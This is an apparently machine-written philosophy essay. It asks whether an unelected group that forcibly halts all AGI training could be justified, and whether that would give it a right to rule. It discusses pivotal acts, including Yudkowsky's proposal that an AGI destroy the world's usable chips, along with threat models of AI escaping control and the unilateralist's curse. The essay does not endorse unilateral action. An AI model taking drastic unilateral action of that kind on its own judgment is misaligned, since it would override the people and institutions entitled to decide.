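# Justified Action and Legitimate Authority in Stopping AGI

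## The case of stopping AGI development without permission

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work that humans can. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing harm, expect that AI well beyond human ability would escape control and could kill everyone. A few of them have concluded that somebody may have to stop the work whether or not the rest of the world agrees. This is a new case of an old problem in political philosophy. A person can be right to use force on others without having any authority over them, but people who use force for good reasons often come to believe that they are in charge.

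Suppose that a group nobody elected or appointed stops every large AI training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in the world. It announces a ban on new runs and enforces it for ten years, stopping any company that starts again. During that time it also begins to license laboratories, monitor their computing, and decide which lines of research may continue. The argument depends only on these effects, so it doesn't matter how the group achieves them. Assume that its members want to prevent a catastrophe and have no interest in getting rich, but leave open whether they are right about the catastrophe.

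The move from a ban to licences and surveillance has a technical reason and need not come from ambition. Better algorithms can make up for limits on hardware, so limits on large training runs do not hold for long unless someone also stops research into better algorithms. A group that began with the narrowest possible ban would meet this problem within a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty against AI far beyond human ability, runs into the same problem.

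The example also differs from what people in AI policy were calling a "unilateral pause" in late 2026, in which one company stops its own training and hopes that others will follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company resumes if the others don't stop. The pausing company restricts only itself, whereas the group in the example forces everyone to pause.

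### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The idea that a single actor might have to stop AGI development without permission comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. His term is "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post, traces the term to a 2015 page on the reference site Arbital, which reserved it for actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Most people seem to have picked up the term from context after 2020. In ordinary use it now means a single act, usually by one group, that ends or greatly reduces the danger of the acute risk period, the time when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.

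In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what that future looks like, and anyone who rushes to lock in an answer will probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out. Stability is impossible while the next AI project might destroy the world, so somebody must first end this period of acute risk. MIRI expected this to take some new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it in time was for a careful project to build an AGI with only the abilities needed for the job.

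MIRI asked that project for tight secrecy, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good, but not for a mandate. The developer might be a small startup or a large multinational collaboration. The omission is understandable because MIRI was asking what would work, but it means that the plan requires the developer to be trustworthy without requiring that anyone authorise it.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for a forceful act on how fast dangerous knowledge spreads. Chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms, so he estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can. In his view, restraint by all the leading developers would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Nor would it help for a careful developer to build a weak, safe system, because a careless one would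 build a stronger system some months later. He concludes that only an act affecting everyone would work, and that no AI capable of such an act would be safe simply because it was weak. His usual example is an act that leaves the world without usable AI chips, which he has said he chose "to be frank about these things being scary".

The forum post on the history of the term "pivotal act" criticizes its current use for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone only postpones the danger. One reply to the post allows that a delay can count if it comes with a way of turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome, or if the act lets people delay for as long as they need. So a group that stopped all training for a month and then did nothing more would have carried out a decisive intervention, an act that by itself stops AGI development everywhere at least for a time,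 but hardly a pivotal act under the strict definition. To get the benefit that justified acting, the group has to keep others from starting again. That is why the running example includes ten years of enforcement, by the end of which the group is doing much of what governments do.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that humanity needs to change course but objects to relying on one agent for the whole change. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, separates the outcome from the way of reaching it. His example is a worldwide defence system able to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed the system, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each put their own part in place, he would call it a pivotal process.

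Most of Critch's reasons concern what happens long before a laboratory acts. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals frightens them, which makes them race harder and take more risks. It must also staff itself with people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether they might turn on the company. A shared process can proceed in steps and alarms others less. Critch has also argued that a laboratory does not need to do everything itself, because it can show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they can help bring in regulation. He would accept humanity having some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, as long as AGI developers are not the ones who plan and build it. The unilateralist's curse is a further worry. When several well-meaning groups could each act alone, the one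 that does tends to be the most mistaken.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Critch's process sounded milder only because he had left vague who would run the worldwide system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. This is a good reply, because even the proposed treaty against superintelligence, which would clearly be a shared process, calls for global enforcement. Its coalition would be led by the United States and China, and it justifies enforcement on the ground that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. A shared process does change who does the compelling, since states already claim authority over the people in their territory and a private group has no such claim. But the problem is only reduced, because a coalition of states has no obvious authority over a state that never joined it.

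The dispute rests on a disagreement about how dangerous situations get better. One critic of Yudkowsky's term, commenting on the forum post, argued that people mostly make complex systems safer by means other than heroic changes. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that a rule of thumb drawn from other complex systems does not help people recognize an exception. The critic replied that heroic acts can matter a great deal but that most safety comes from elsewhere, citing nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one strong intervention. Neither could cite a case that settles the disagreement.

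Acting by agreement currently has far more open support than acting alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They also wrote that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to do this. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). A group that acted alone now would share its aim with many insiders, and could argue that none of them had the means to achieve it by agreement.

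### Two questions about one act

Yudkowsky and Critch argue mostly about what would work and what would backfire. Suppose the danger was real, nobody else would have acted in time, and the group's stop did far more good than harm. The group may then have acted permissibly, meaning that its act was not wrong, all things considered. It would still be an open question whether the group has a right to rule, so that a company receiving one of its orders in the sixth year has a duty to obey.

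An action can be justified without giving the person who takes it authority over others. Suppose a woman who lives on a mountain road discovers one night that the bridge beyond her house has collapsed. She parks her car across both lanes and refuses to move it, and a driver who is late for a flight has to turn back. Hardly anyone would say that she did wrong. A week later, the highway department has put up its own barriers, but she is still out there, telling drivers which other roads they may take and asking to look in their luggage. The drivers have no obligation to comply.

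The driver did not owe her obedience on the first night either. The missing bridge gave him an excellent reason to stop, and her word was good evidence that it was gone. If she had also told him to switch off his radio, he would have had no reason to do it. A legitimate authority gives people what philosophers call a content-independent reason, a reason to do something because the authority commanded it, whatever the merits of the command. For example, if the highway department mistakenly closes a sound bridge because of a bad survey, most people would still say that drivers should respect the barrier until someone corrects the mistake.

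The bridge case is easier than the AGI case in one way. Anyone who doubts the woman can inspect the bridge in daylight, but if the group succeeds, the catastrophe it feared never happens, so nobody can confirm the danger by observing it.

Lawyers have begun to separate the means of stopping an AI system from the authority to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, treats authority as a matter of who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection, and holds that the technical ability to stop something is not enough. Political philosophy has a corresponding distinction between justifying an institution and showing that it may rule, which A. John Simmons has argued for most forcefully.

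### Four kinds of right

A defender of the group will probably say that it "had a right" to stop the training runs. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the 1910s, showed that lawyers used "right" to mean several different things, and moral philosophers have since adopted his distinctions. Four of the positions he distinguished matter for this example.

- A person has a *liberty* to do something when they have no duty not to do it. If the stop was permissible, the group had a liberty to carry it out. A liberty places no duty on anyone else, so a company that somehow kept its run going would not, on this ground alone, have wronged the group.
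- A *claim* is a right that someone else do or not do something, and that person has the matching duty. Before the stop, each company had a claim that outsiders leave its computers alone, and the group had the same duty as everyone else to respect it.
- A *power* is the ability to change other people's rights and duties, for example by giving a binding order. Suppose the group refuses a university a licence for an experiment. If the group has a power here, its refusal makes it wrong for the university to go ahead with work that was innocent the day before. Strength is no guide to this, since the group can obviously stop the experiment either way.
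- An *immunity* is protection from having one's own rights and duties changed by another. If the group has no power over the university, the university has an immunity against it, and the letter refusing the licence leaves the university's duties exactly where they were.

On the traditional view, a right to rule combines a power to impose duties, a claim that subjects carry them out, and a liberty to enforce them. If it was permissible for the group to stop AGI development, the group had a liberty to do one thing on one occasion, which falls far short of a right to rule.

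Some philosophers would make the bundle smaller. Arthur Isak Applbaum, in his 2019 book *Legitimacy*, drops the claim to obedience. He holds that a legitimate government has a moral power to impose and enforce legal duties, and that its subjects have no immunity against this power but do not always have a moral duty to obey. On this view, someone who drives five miles an hour over the speed limit wrongs nobody but still cannot complain about the fine. David Lefkowitz, in his review of *Legitimacy*, objects that a law that only attaches a penalty to an action gives citizens a prudential reason to avoid it, which he finds hard to reconcile with Applbaum's own respect for people as moral agents. He asks why we should not say instead that subjects must either obey or engage in suitably restrained civil disobedience.

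Applbaum's smaller bundle would not give the group legitimate authority. It still contains a power, which he grants only to a government that protects its subjects' freedom and counts them as members with a part in its decisions. A self-appointed group that gives only its own members a part in its decisions does not meet that condition.

### What "legitimate" means

The word "legitimate" is more confusing than "right" because people in an argument can use it in different senses without noticing. Many philosophers mean a right to rule. Others mean only that a state or other body is morally permitted to coerce people, and in that sense a group that bans AGI development is legitimate for as long as its ban is justified. Lawyers often mean that an act is lawful. Social scientists, following Max Weber, tend to mean that the people under a regime accept it as rightful, which can be measured with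 a survey.

The group could gain or lose legal recognition and public support separately. A treaty might recognise the group in the eighth year of the ban, which would immediately make it lawful. Most people might approve of it, including in countries whose governments do not. Legal recognition or public support might help establish a right to rule, but that would need a separate argument.

Writing on AI governance contains the same ambiguity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for "a legitimate authority" to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, perhaps for decades. Its examples of such an authority are the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. All have official standing of some kind, but the US government's standing to govern research in its own country does not obviously extend to India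 or France. The paper also concedes that if a halt came about because the United States had gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, its power over the rest of the world would be "very unilateral", a worry that makes little sense if "legitimate" means only "official".

From here on, "legitimate authority" means a moral right to rule in the full traditional sense, which is a right to impose binding duties on others, to be obeyed, and to enforce those duties. An act is "permissible" if it is not wrong and "lawful" if the law allows it. A regime is "accepted" if people go along with it.

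## How to judge whether the act was permissible

No established code covers a private group that stops all AGI development, so any judgment has to borrow from the ethics of self-defence and war, which deal with people who harm others to prevent something worse. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar, 2012) lists four conditions for justified self-defence on which philosophers generally agree. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to those of the person who bears the force, and the force must be both proportionate to the harm it averts and necessary to avert it. *Ours to question why* (Fabre, 2025) finds similar conditions in public debate about war. It also finds a demand for reliable evidence that the cause is real, which matters a great deal for AGI.

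Traditional just war theory also requires that a legitimate authority wage the war. If the same requirement applies to stopping AGI, the group's act was impermissible from the start, because the group was not a legitimate authority. But several philosophers think the other tests make this one redundant, so it makes sense to apply those first and then see whether this one adds anything.

### Companies and bystanders

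A worldwide stop harms both the companies whose training runs end and people who had nothing to do with those runs. The group needs a separate justification for each of these harms.

Those who act to stop AGI can appeal to liability to justify harming the companies building it. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, explains that people can lose their normal right against harm by posing or contributing to a threat of serious unjust harm. A defender does not wrong them by inflicting harm that is necessary and proportionate. If a company's next training run would produce an AI that escapes control and kills people, the company has lost its right against outside interference with that run.

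Liability is harder to establish for people further from the laboratory. Many philosophers base it on responsibility for a wrongful threat, and Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this view. Munitions workers, taxpayers and voters all contribute to an unjust war. If a small contribution is enough to forfeit the right to life, many civilians are liable to be killed, but if it takes a large one, many soldiers keep that right too. AI development has similar contributors, such as chip makers, investors and paying subscribers.

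The problem is milder for AI because the group wants to end training runs, which can be done without killing anyone. A modest share of responsibility could plausibly be enough to justify this, even against a laboratory that trains a dangerous model because it sincerely believes a rival would build a worse one. If stopping the runs involved killing engineers, the dilemma would be as serious as before.

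Bystanders have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed. A hospital may depend on the same computers as a training run, and a patient may be waiting for a drug that AI research would have found. The group can offer them only a lesser-evil justification, which means that they still have their rights, but preventing a far greater harm overrides them. Parry's example is a war that kills some civilians as a side effect and saves far more from genocide. People whose rights are overridden may still have a complaint, and perhaps a claim to compensation.

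In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a passer-by diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most non-consequentialist philosophers think the passer-by may divert it but doesn't have to. Helen Frowe argues that in nearly all such cases, a person who has a lesser-evil justification must act on it. She starts from a general duty to minimise harm to others, at least where doing so violates no rights and requires no unreasonable sacrifice from the rescuer. In *Must we turn the trolley?*, Lillehammer (2023) defends the usual view.

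If Frowe is right, a group with a lesser-evil justification for stopping AGI would usually do wrong by holding back. This doesn't make the justification easier to get, but a group that wrongly believes it has one will also believe it has to act, so there is good reason to check the other tests carefully.

### Necessity

Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with everything else the actor could have done. This distinction, from Lazar's encyclopedia entry, matters here because stopping AGI can look much better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice if the actor had a better option.

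The group has alternatives, including the international effort to pace AI research that AI company employees have asked the US government to support. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, has much smaller risks than a race. The paper criticizes governments that want to win the race, but a private group that wants to end it has to consider the same options. The paper also lists preventive war among the AI risks that could kill 100 million people or more. A government whose laboratories suddenly shut down might well suspect a foreign attack, so the group could start such a war.

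An act may be permissible even if a lawful alternative existed. Lazar points out that some other option nearly always has some chance of working, so nobody would ever reach a literal "last resort". When diplomacy would do less harm but is also less likely to succeed, the defender has to ask whether the reduction in harm justifies the lower chance of success. It isn't enough for the group to say that negotiations might fail, or for its critics to say that they hadn't failed yet.

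Timing makes this worse, because the earlier the group acts, the more time remains for other methods, but if it waits until nothing else could work, it may be too late. Lazar says that a preventive war could in principle meet the test, but that in practice people almost always overestimate how well force will work and overlook its side effects, so he wants international law to keep its restrictions. The same bias would presumably affect people who have spent years worrying about AGI.

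### Chance of success, and private violence

Many lists of conditions for a just war include a reasonable prospect of success. Lazar thinks this matters only because it affects whether an act meets the other conditions. In his view, a hopeless act causes harm without achieving anything, but an act that is unlikely to succeed may be permissible if it is the best option available.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that partial success against AGI is worth very little, because shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people who would otherwise die. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher left, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. Yudkowsky concludes that private violence cannot prevent extinction, however certain the attacker is of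 the danger. He compares the attacker to a parent who is 99.9% sure that their child has cancer, but who still has no reason to kill puppies because that would not cure the child.

Yudkowsky was writing after an attacker used an incendiary weapon on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. He wrote that Altman should fear no force except the ordinary lawful force of governments. Groups that campaign against AGI development condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and argued that peaceful movements give frightened people an alternative to acting alone. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the institute's statement (2026). Stop AI, a protest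 group, said it did not condone any violence, according to Common Dreams.

One would expect this restraint from people who believe in the danger but also believe that violence wouldn't reduce it. Some people still find it puzzling, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Yudkowsky adds that violence makes a movement lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. Some of his readers doubted the statistics he cited on the success of nonviolent movements, arguing that violent movements that win tend to rewrite their history. Even if they are right, their objection doesn't affect his point about the AI industry.

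The group in the running example avoids the objection from futility only because the example assumes that the group stops everyone, everywhere. Real people who think they are in that position are almost certainly wrong. Even in the example, much of the benefit depends on the group keeping control for years, which raises other problems.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth and has a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years if nobody acts. Some developers might evade the ban, or it might collapse, so assume that stopping development lowers the chance only to 6%. That reduction of 4 percentage points averts 320 million deaths in expectation, meaning as an average weighted by probability.

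The act could also harm bystanders. Suppose disrupted services and delayed medical advances cause 3 million deaths, and a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people adds 5 million expected deaths. The expected total is 8 million, so the act averts forty deaths for each one it causes. A lesser-evil justification requires the harm averted to be far greater than the harm done. Nobody knows exactly how much greater, but suppose it must be ten times as great.

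| Risk without the act | Risk with the act | Expected deaths averted | Deaths averted per death caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 320 million | 40 |
| 5% | 3% | 160 million | 20 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 32 million | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 3.2 million | 0.4 |

The act passes if the risk without it is more than 2.5%. At 1%, it does more good than harm, but not enough to override bystanders' rights. At 0.1%, it does more harm than good.

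Necessity is harder to satisfy. Suppose governments could negotiate a slowdown that removes three-tenths of the risk and causes half a million deaths. At a starting risk of 10%, the forcible stop saves 80 million more people than the slowdown and causes 7.5 million more deaths. It therefore saves just under eleven additional people for each additional death, and barely passes. At 5%, the ratio falls to about five and the stop is unnecessary, although it still averts twenty deaths for each one it causes when compared with doing nothing.

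The other inputs matter too. If the chance of war were 10% instead of 1%, the act would fail even at a starting risk of 10%, because it would avert only about six deaths for each one it caused. But people disagree most widely about the starting risk. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. A Lawfare reviewer of his recent book with Nate Soares considers that thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions. Two people who agreed on every other number could reach opposite verdicts about the group if one put the starting risk at 10% and the other at 0.1%.

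Someone could try to avoid the dispute by also counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The averted loss would then be so large that even a tiny risk of extinction would justify almost any harm to people alive now, so this argument is a poor way to check whether a particular group was justified.

### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

An act is right on the facts (fact-relative permissibility) if it was permissible given how things really were, including what would have happened otherwise. It is right on the evidence (evidence-relative permissibility) if it was permissible given what the actor had good reason to believe. Lazar discusses a police officer who shoots a man pretending to be a suicide bomber as a prank. The officer's belief was reasonable, and the prankster's fault excuses the officer from guilt. Lazar still doubts that the killing was permissible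 on the facts, since the man was no threat to anyone.

If the evidence supported the group's 10% estimate, there was a 90% chance that no catastrophe was coming. If none was coming, the group would have shut down an industry and harmed bystanders to prevent something that was never going to happen, but it could still have been right to act on the evidence it had.

The companies might object that they were as harmless as the prankster, but this objection has two replies. First, a company can wrong people just by exposing them to a serious risk. If a man drives blindfolded through a town, others may force him off the road even if the streets ahead happen to be empty. Second, some developers have helped create the belief that they are dangerous. PauseAI notes that many of the people building advanced AI share its concern about the risks. Neither reply applies to bystanders, who did not create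 the risk or the belief.

Being right on the evidence takes more than sincerity. The group needs evidence that would persuade a careful person who didn't already share its outlook. It also has to weigh the evidence against its view, including the fact that other careful people looked at the same question and decided not to act.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everyone. Suppose that stopping AGI development would be a mistake, and that ten groups are able to do it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do it, the chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. In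 general, if N actors each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The problem can arise even if no group is selfish or biased towards action, because the group that most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone. The effect would be weaker if the groups' errors were correlated, for example because they all read the same forums. But their agreement would then also be weaker evidence, since ten groups that copied one argument have only that argument between them.

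The curse should greatly reduce a lone actor's confidence. Suppose each of the same ten groups would have a 60% chance of recognising a good stop, which is another invented number. One group starts at even odds and comes out in favour. That finding is six times as likely if the stop is good as if it is bad, so the group should now be about 86% confident that the stop is good. Then it learns that the other nine considered the stop and decided against it. The chance of all nine doing so is about 1 in 3,800 if the stop is good and 39% if it is bad, so the group's confidence should fall below 0.5%.

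That fall is so steep because the other nine considered the question and rejected the stop on its merits. If they never thought about it, or agreed with the group but feared prison, their inaction is much weaker evidence against the stop. A group that acts alone will usually have to guess which is true, and it has an obvious motive to guess that the others were afraid.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor who can't consult the others should assume that it is the most optimistic of them and estimate the value of acting on that basis. In their model, where estimates are typically off by one unit, the only possible actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two possible actors and to 1 with four. They also suggest deferring to existing laws or a majority vote. An actor can follow this policy, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought,"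 and still believe that it was right.

A defender of the group can apply the same argument to AGI developers. One actor can also impose AGI on everyone, and if ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that their system is safe, somebody will probably build an unsafe one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national law doesn't help when countries differ, because the most optimistic country will allow the project. They also extend the curse to vetoes, since one mistaken refusal blocks a treaty that needs every state to agree. So the curse is a reason to distrust the developers and the states that refuse as well as the group, but it doesn't give the group any more reason to trust itself.

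The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, relies heavily on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did some good.

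Ellsberg is also a poor model for the group. He gave the public information and let them decide what to do, whereas the group decides for the public. A better precedent is the moratorium American microbiologists agreed on in 1974 for recombinant DNA research, a kind of genetic engineering. It lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the research.

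### Whether permission already requires authority

The tests so far treat the group's lack of a mandate as a matter of evidence and alternatives, but traditional just war theory gives it a much larger role. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that, under this theory, a war that would have the best overall outcome can still be wrong if no competent authority declared it. Augustine and Aquinas treated this condition as central, and Parry's earlier article *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency* (2015) notes that Confucian writers on war had a similar one. If the condition applies to stopping AGI, the group's act was wrong whatever its expected benefits and harms. Authority would then have to be considered when judging whether the act was permissible, rather than afterwards.

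The objection treats authority to fight and authority to rule as the same thing. A government that goes to war may have authority from its own citizens to fight on their behalf, but that gives it no right to rule the people on the other side, who owe it no obedience even if its cause is just. So failing the traditional condition could make the group's act wrong, but even a permissible act would not give the group a right to rule the companies and countries it stopped.

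It is still disputed whether the act was wrong because the group lacked authority. Parry uses the term "restrictive authority criterion" for the claim that only certain bodies can fight justly. Its opponents start from ordinary self-defence. They argue that nobody needs a licence to use force to save another person from an attacker, and that a just war is many such acts added together. Fabre, in an earlier book that Parry quotes, holds that even unorganised groups and individuals can have the right to go to war. On this view, a state's size and organisation matter only because they affect things like its chance of success. The group's lack of a mandate would count against it only by affecting the results of the tests already applied.

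Lazar takes a middle position in *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016). He argues that fighting without authorisation from the community one claims to fight for counts morally against a war, and should be weighed in judging whether the war is proportionate. Some wars would therefore be proportionate only if a democracy fought them. This is partly because an unauthorised government spends its people's resources and uses their name. A self-funded group that speaks only for itself avoids much of that problem, although it still exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

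He also argues that authorisation provides reasons to fight, since a government may defend its citizens' interest in governing themselves only if they have authorised it to. Saving lives doesn't require a mandate, so the group can still appeal to that reason. But it can't easily claim to be protecting humanity's right to choose its own future, because nobody authorised it to.

Parry asks whether authority has a role in the ethics of self-defence. If Angela attacks Vicky and Vicky competently refuses Rachel's help, it seems wrong for Rachel to step in, even though Angela is liable to defensive force. Perhaps someone defending a large group also needs its consent, but members of large groups disagree. Parry imagines ten hostages whose captors are torturing them. Eight are committed to nonviolence and refuse rescue, and two want it. He thinks a rescuer may clearly go ahead, so a majority can't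 veto the defence of those who want it. On that reasoning, a group trying to prevent extinction might need the consent of only one person.

Stopping AGI differs from shooting the kidnappers in ways that Parry thinks strengthen the case for consent. It harms the people it is meant to protect, and harms bystanders for their sake. The more the intended beneficiaries reject the benefit, the harder it is to justify harming others to provide it. Stopping AGI also affects collective goods, such as a country's ability to decide its own policy, which seem to call for a collective decision. PauseAI says that most people want a pause in advanced AI development. If so, a private group trying to stop AGI has some support for its aim, but people who want their governments to pause AI have not agreed to let the group do it by force.

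Two further proposals make the condition practical. Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, thinks that under ideal conditions every requirement for going to war reduces to proportionality, but he would keep authority and last resort as separate principles in the real world. Jordy Rocheleau, who makes authorisation a necessary condition, allows other bodies to authorise force if the UN Security Council fails to act, provided that each move to a lower authority is itself justified. That would help a coalition of states, but a private group that authorised itself would rank lowest among these bodies, if it counted at all.

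Yudkowsky's preference for law gives another reason to care who acts. He thinks force is less threatening when it is predictable and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn and follow. One of his readers objected that states can be capricious and that others can follow settled norms, as Parliament arguably did against Charles I. The objection is fair, but the group's first act would still not be predictable in this sense, because companies that had broken no existing rule could not have avoided it.

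Lack of authority therefore counts against the act but does not always make it wrong. In the invented example, if acting without a mandate raised the required ratio from ten to twenty, the starting risk would have to exceed 5% instead of 2.5% for the stop to be permissible. That would change the verdict in marginal cases but not in the 10% case, at least when the stop is compared with doing nothing. In practice, the verdict depends mostly on whether the group could have asked for authorisation. If a government or coalition would have authorised a similar stop in time, acting without authorisation was unnecessary and so wrong. If the group asked and competent people who understood the danger refused, it had strong evidence that it was mistaken. The group's case is strongest if the danger was clear, there was no time to ask, and the people it could have asked would probably have said yes.

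## What rights a justified act gives its actor

In the group's strongest case, the danger was clear, there was no time to ask anyone, and stopping the runs was permissible. Its members now write to every AI company in the world to say which research may continue and on what terms. Whether the companies have a duty to follow these terms depends on what rights a permissible act gives the person who performs it.

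### A good institution and a right to rule

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that justifying the state means answering the anarchist, because people ask for a justification when they suspect that something is wrong. The anarchist holds that every state does wrong by its nature or leaves people worse off than they would be without one. A defender can answer by describing a kind of state that could really exist, that is morally acceptable on balance, and that people have reason to prefer to any feasible life without a state. Simmons calls this a generic evaluation, meaning one that concerns an arrangement's general merits, such as its justice or the good it does for its subjects as a whole.

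A favourable generic evaluation doesn't show that a particular person has to obey a particular government. Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable and have happy customers, but it can't bill someone who never bought a policy. Whether a person owes the company money depends on their past dealings, and Simmons calls the assessment of that history a transactional evaluation. He puts most weight on free consent, while other philosophers look to the benefits people have received. Since each person has her own history with the state, a government can have a right to rule one resident but not her neighbour.

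Simmons calls a state legitimate only if it has a right to rule in the full traditional sense, and that right must be exclusive. Some readers object that he separates legitimacy too sharply from a state's merits, because a good state is good precisely in how it treats its subjects. He replies that even just states treat some people badly, and that giving others a benefit they never asked for doesn't give anyone a right to direct them. The second point applies to the group because, if it did prevent extinction, it gave everyone alive an enormous benefit that almost nobody had requested. On this view, the survivors are like a man whom a stranger has pulled out of a river, who may owe her thanks but doesn't have to let her decide where he lives.

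A defender of the group could argue instead that the world is safer with some body that can stop AGI development than with none. That may be true, but it supports a treaty organisation or a rival group equally well, so it can't show that this group should have that power.

The standard is so high that Simmons thinks no existing state has a right to rule even a majority of its subjects. This doesn't show that the group is as well placed as the government of France. Simmons also thinks that some states without a right to rule still deserve support for the good they do. And some of France's subjects, such as its public officials, have promised to obey it, while nobody outside the group has promised to obey the group. Many philosophers reject the standard altogether, including Kantians, who think that people have a duty to live under common laws whether or not they consent.

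### Acts that anyone may do

Simmons ends his article by adding that states can also be judged by their individual acts and policies. He thinks even the government of the Third Reich was justified in prohibiting rape and punishing rapists, although it had no right to rule and its subjects would have been better off with no government. It was justified because anyone would have been justified in doing the same. Similarly, anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp it, without any special authority.

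If the group was justified, its justification was of the same kind as the passenger's. The passenger may push the swimmer away because the swimmer endangers the boat, so everyone else on board may do so too. If two swimmers arrived at once, passengers on opposite sides could each push one away. If doing this made someone captain, the boat would have two captains, each with a duty to obey the other. Similarly, two groups on different continents could each stop half of the world's dangerous runs. This could not give either group an exclusive right to rule, because both would have it.

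The permission is also limited to what the danger calls for. The passenger may keep the swimmer off for as long as the boat might sink, but this gives him no authority over the drinking water, or over anyone once a ship has rescued them. The others may choose him to divide the water because he stayed calm, or they may prefer someone else because of what he did to the swimmer.

The group can fairly object that its danger lasts the whole decade, since somebody could start another run next month or in the ninth year. But a longer danger only prolongs the permission to stop dangerous runs. It doesn't give the group other powers, such as deciding which harmless research a university may do.

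Critics have charged that Simmons can't consistently say that a state with no right to rule may still enforce the law. He holds that a state has a right to rule if and only if its subjects have a duty to obey, that a state's merits don't give it this right, and that people are naturally free until they consent. If so, a government is a group of strangers to any subject who never consented to it, and it is hard to explain why these strangers, rather than others, may police the country. If the reason is that they are better organised or know the place better, then a sufficiently well-run foreign state may also tax and conscript the same people, which nearly everyone denies.

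The charge is strong against taxes and conscription, which seem to depend on some relationship between the state and the person who pays or serves. It is weaker against Simmons's own example of stopping a rape, which a passer-by of any nationality may do. Ending a training run that is about to kill people resembles that example, while a licensing system for laboratories looks much more like a tax. So if the critics are right, the group has even less claim to run such a system than Simmons's theory suggests, but ending the training run is as justified as before.

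### The stop in Hohfeld's terms

Hohfeld's distinctions between liberties, claims and powers show how little a group gains from being justified in stopping AGI. The table compares that group's position with the one it would have if it also had a right to rule.

| Question | What a yes would require | After a justified stop | With a right to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the group stop the runs? | A liberty to stop them | Yes | Yes |
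| Must others let it? | A claim against interference | Not because of the liberty | Yes |
| Must they obey its later orders? | A power to impose duties | No | Yes |
| Must they leave enforcement to it alone? | A claim to be the only enforcer | No | Yes |

Even if the group may stop the runs, others don't necessarily have to let it, because a permission to use force on someone doesn't settle what that person may do in response. *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, an extract from a philosophy paper on the philosophers' blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives the example of boxing. Both boxers have waived their right not to be punched, so each may punch the other, but each may also block or duck without doing wrong.

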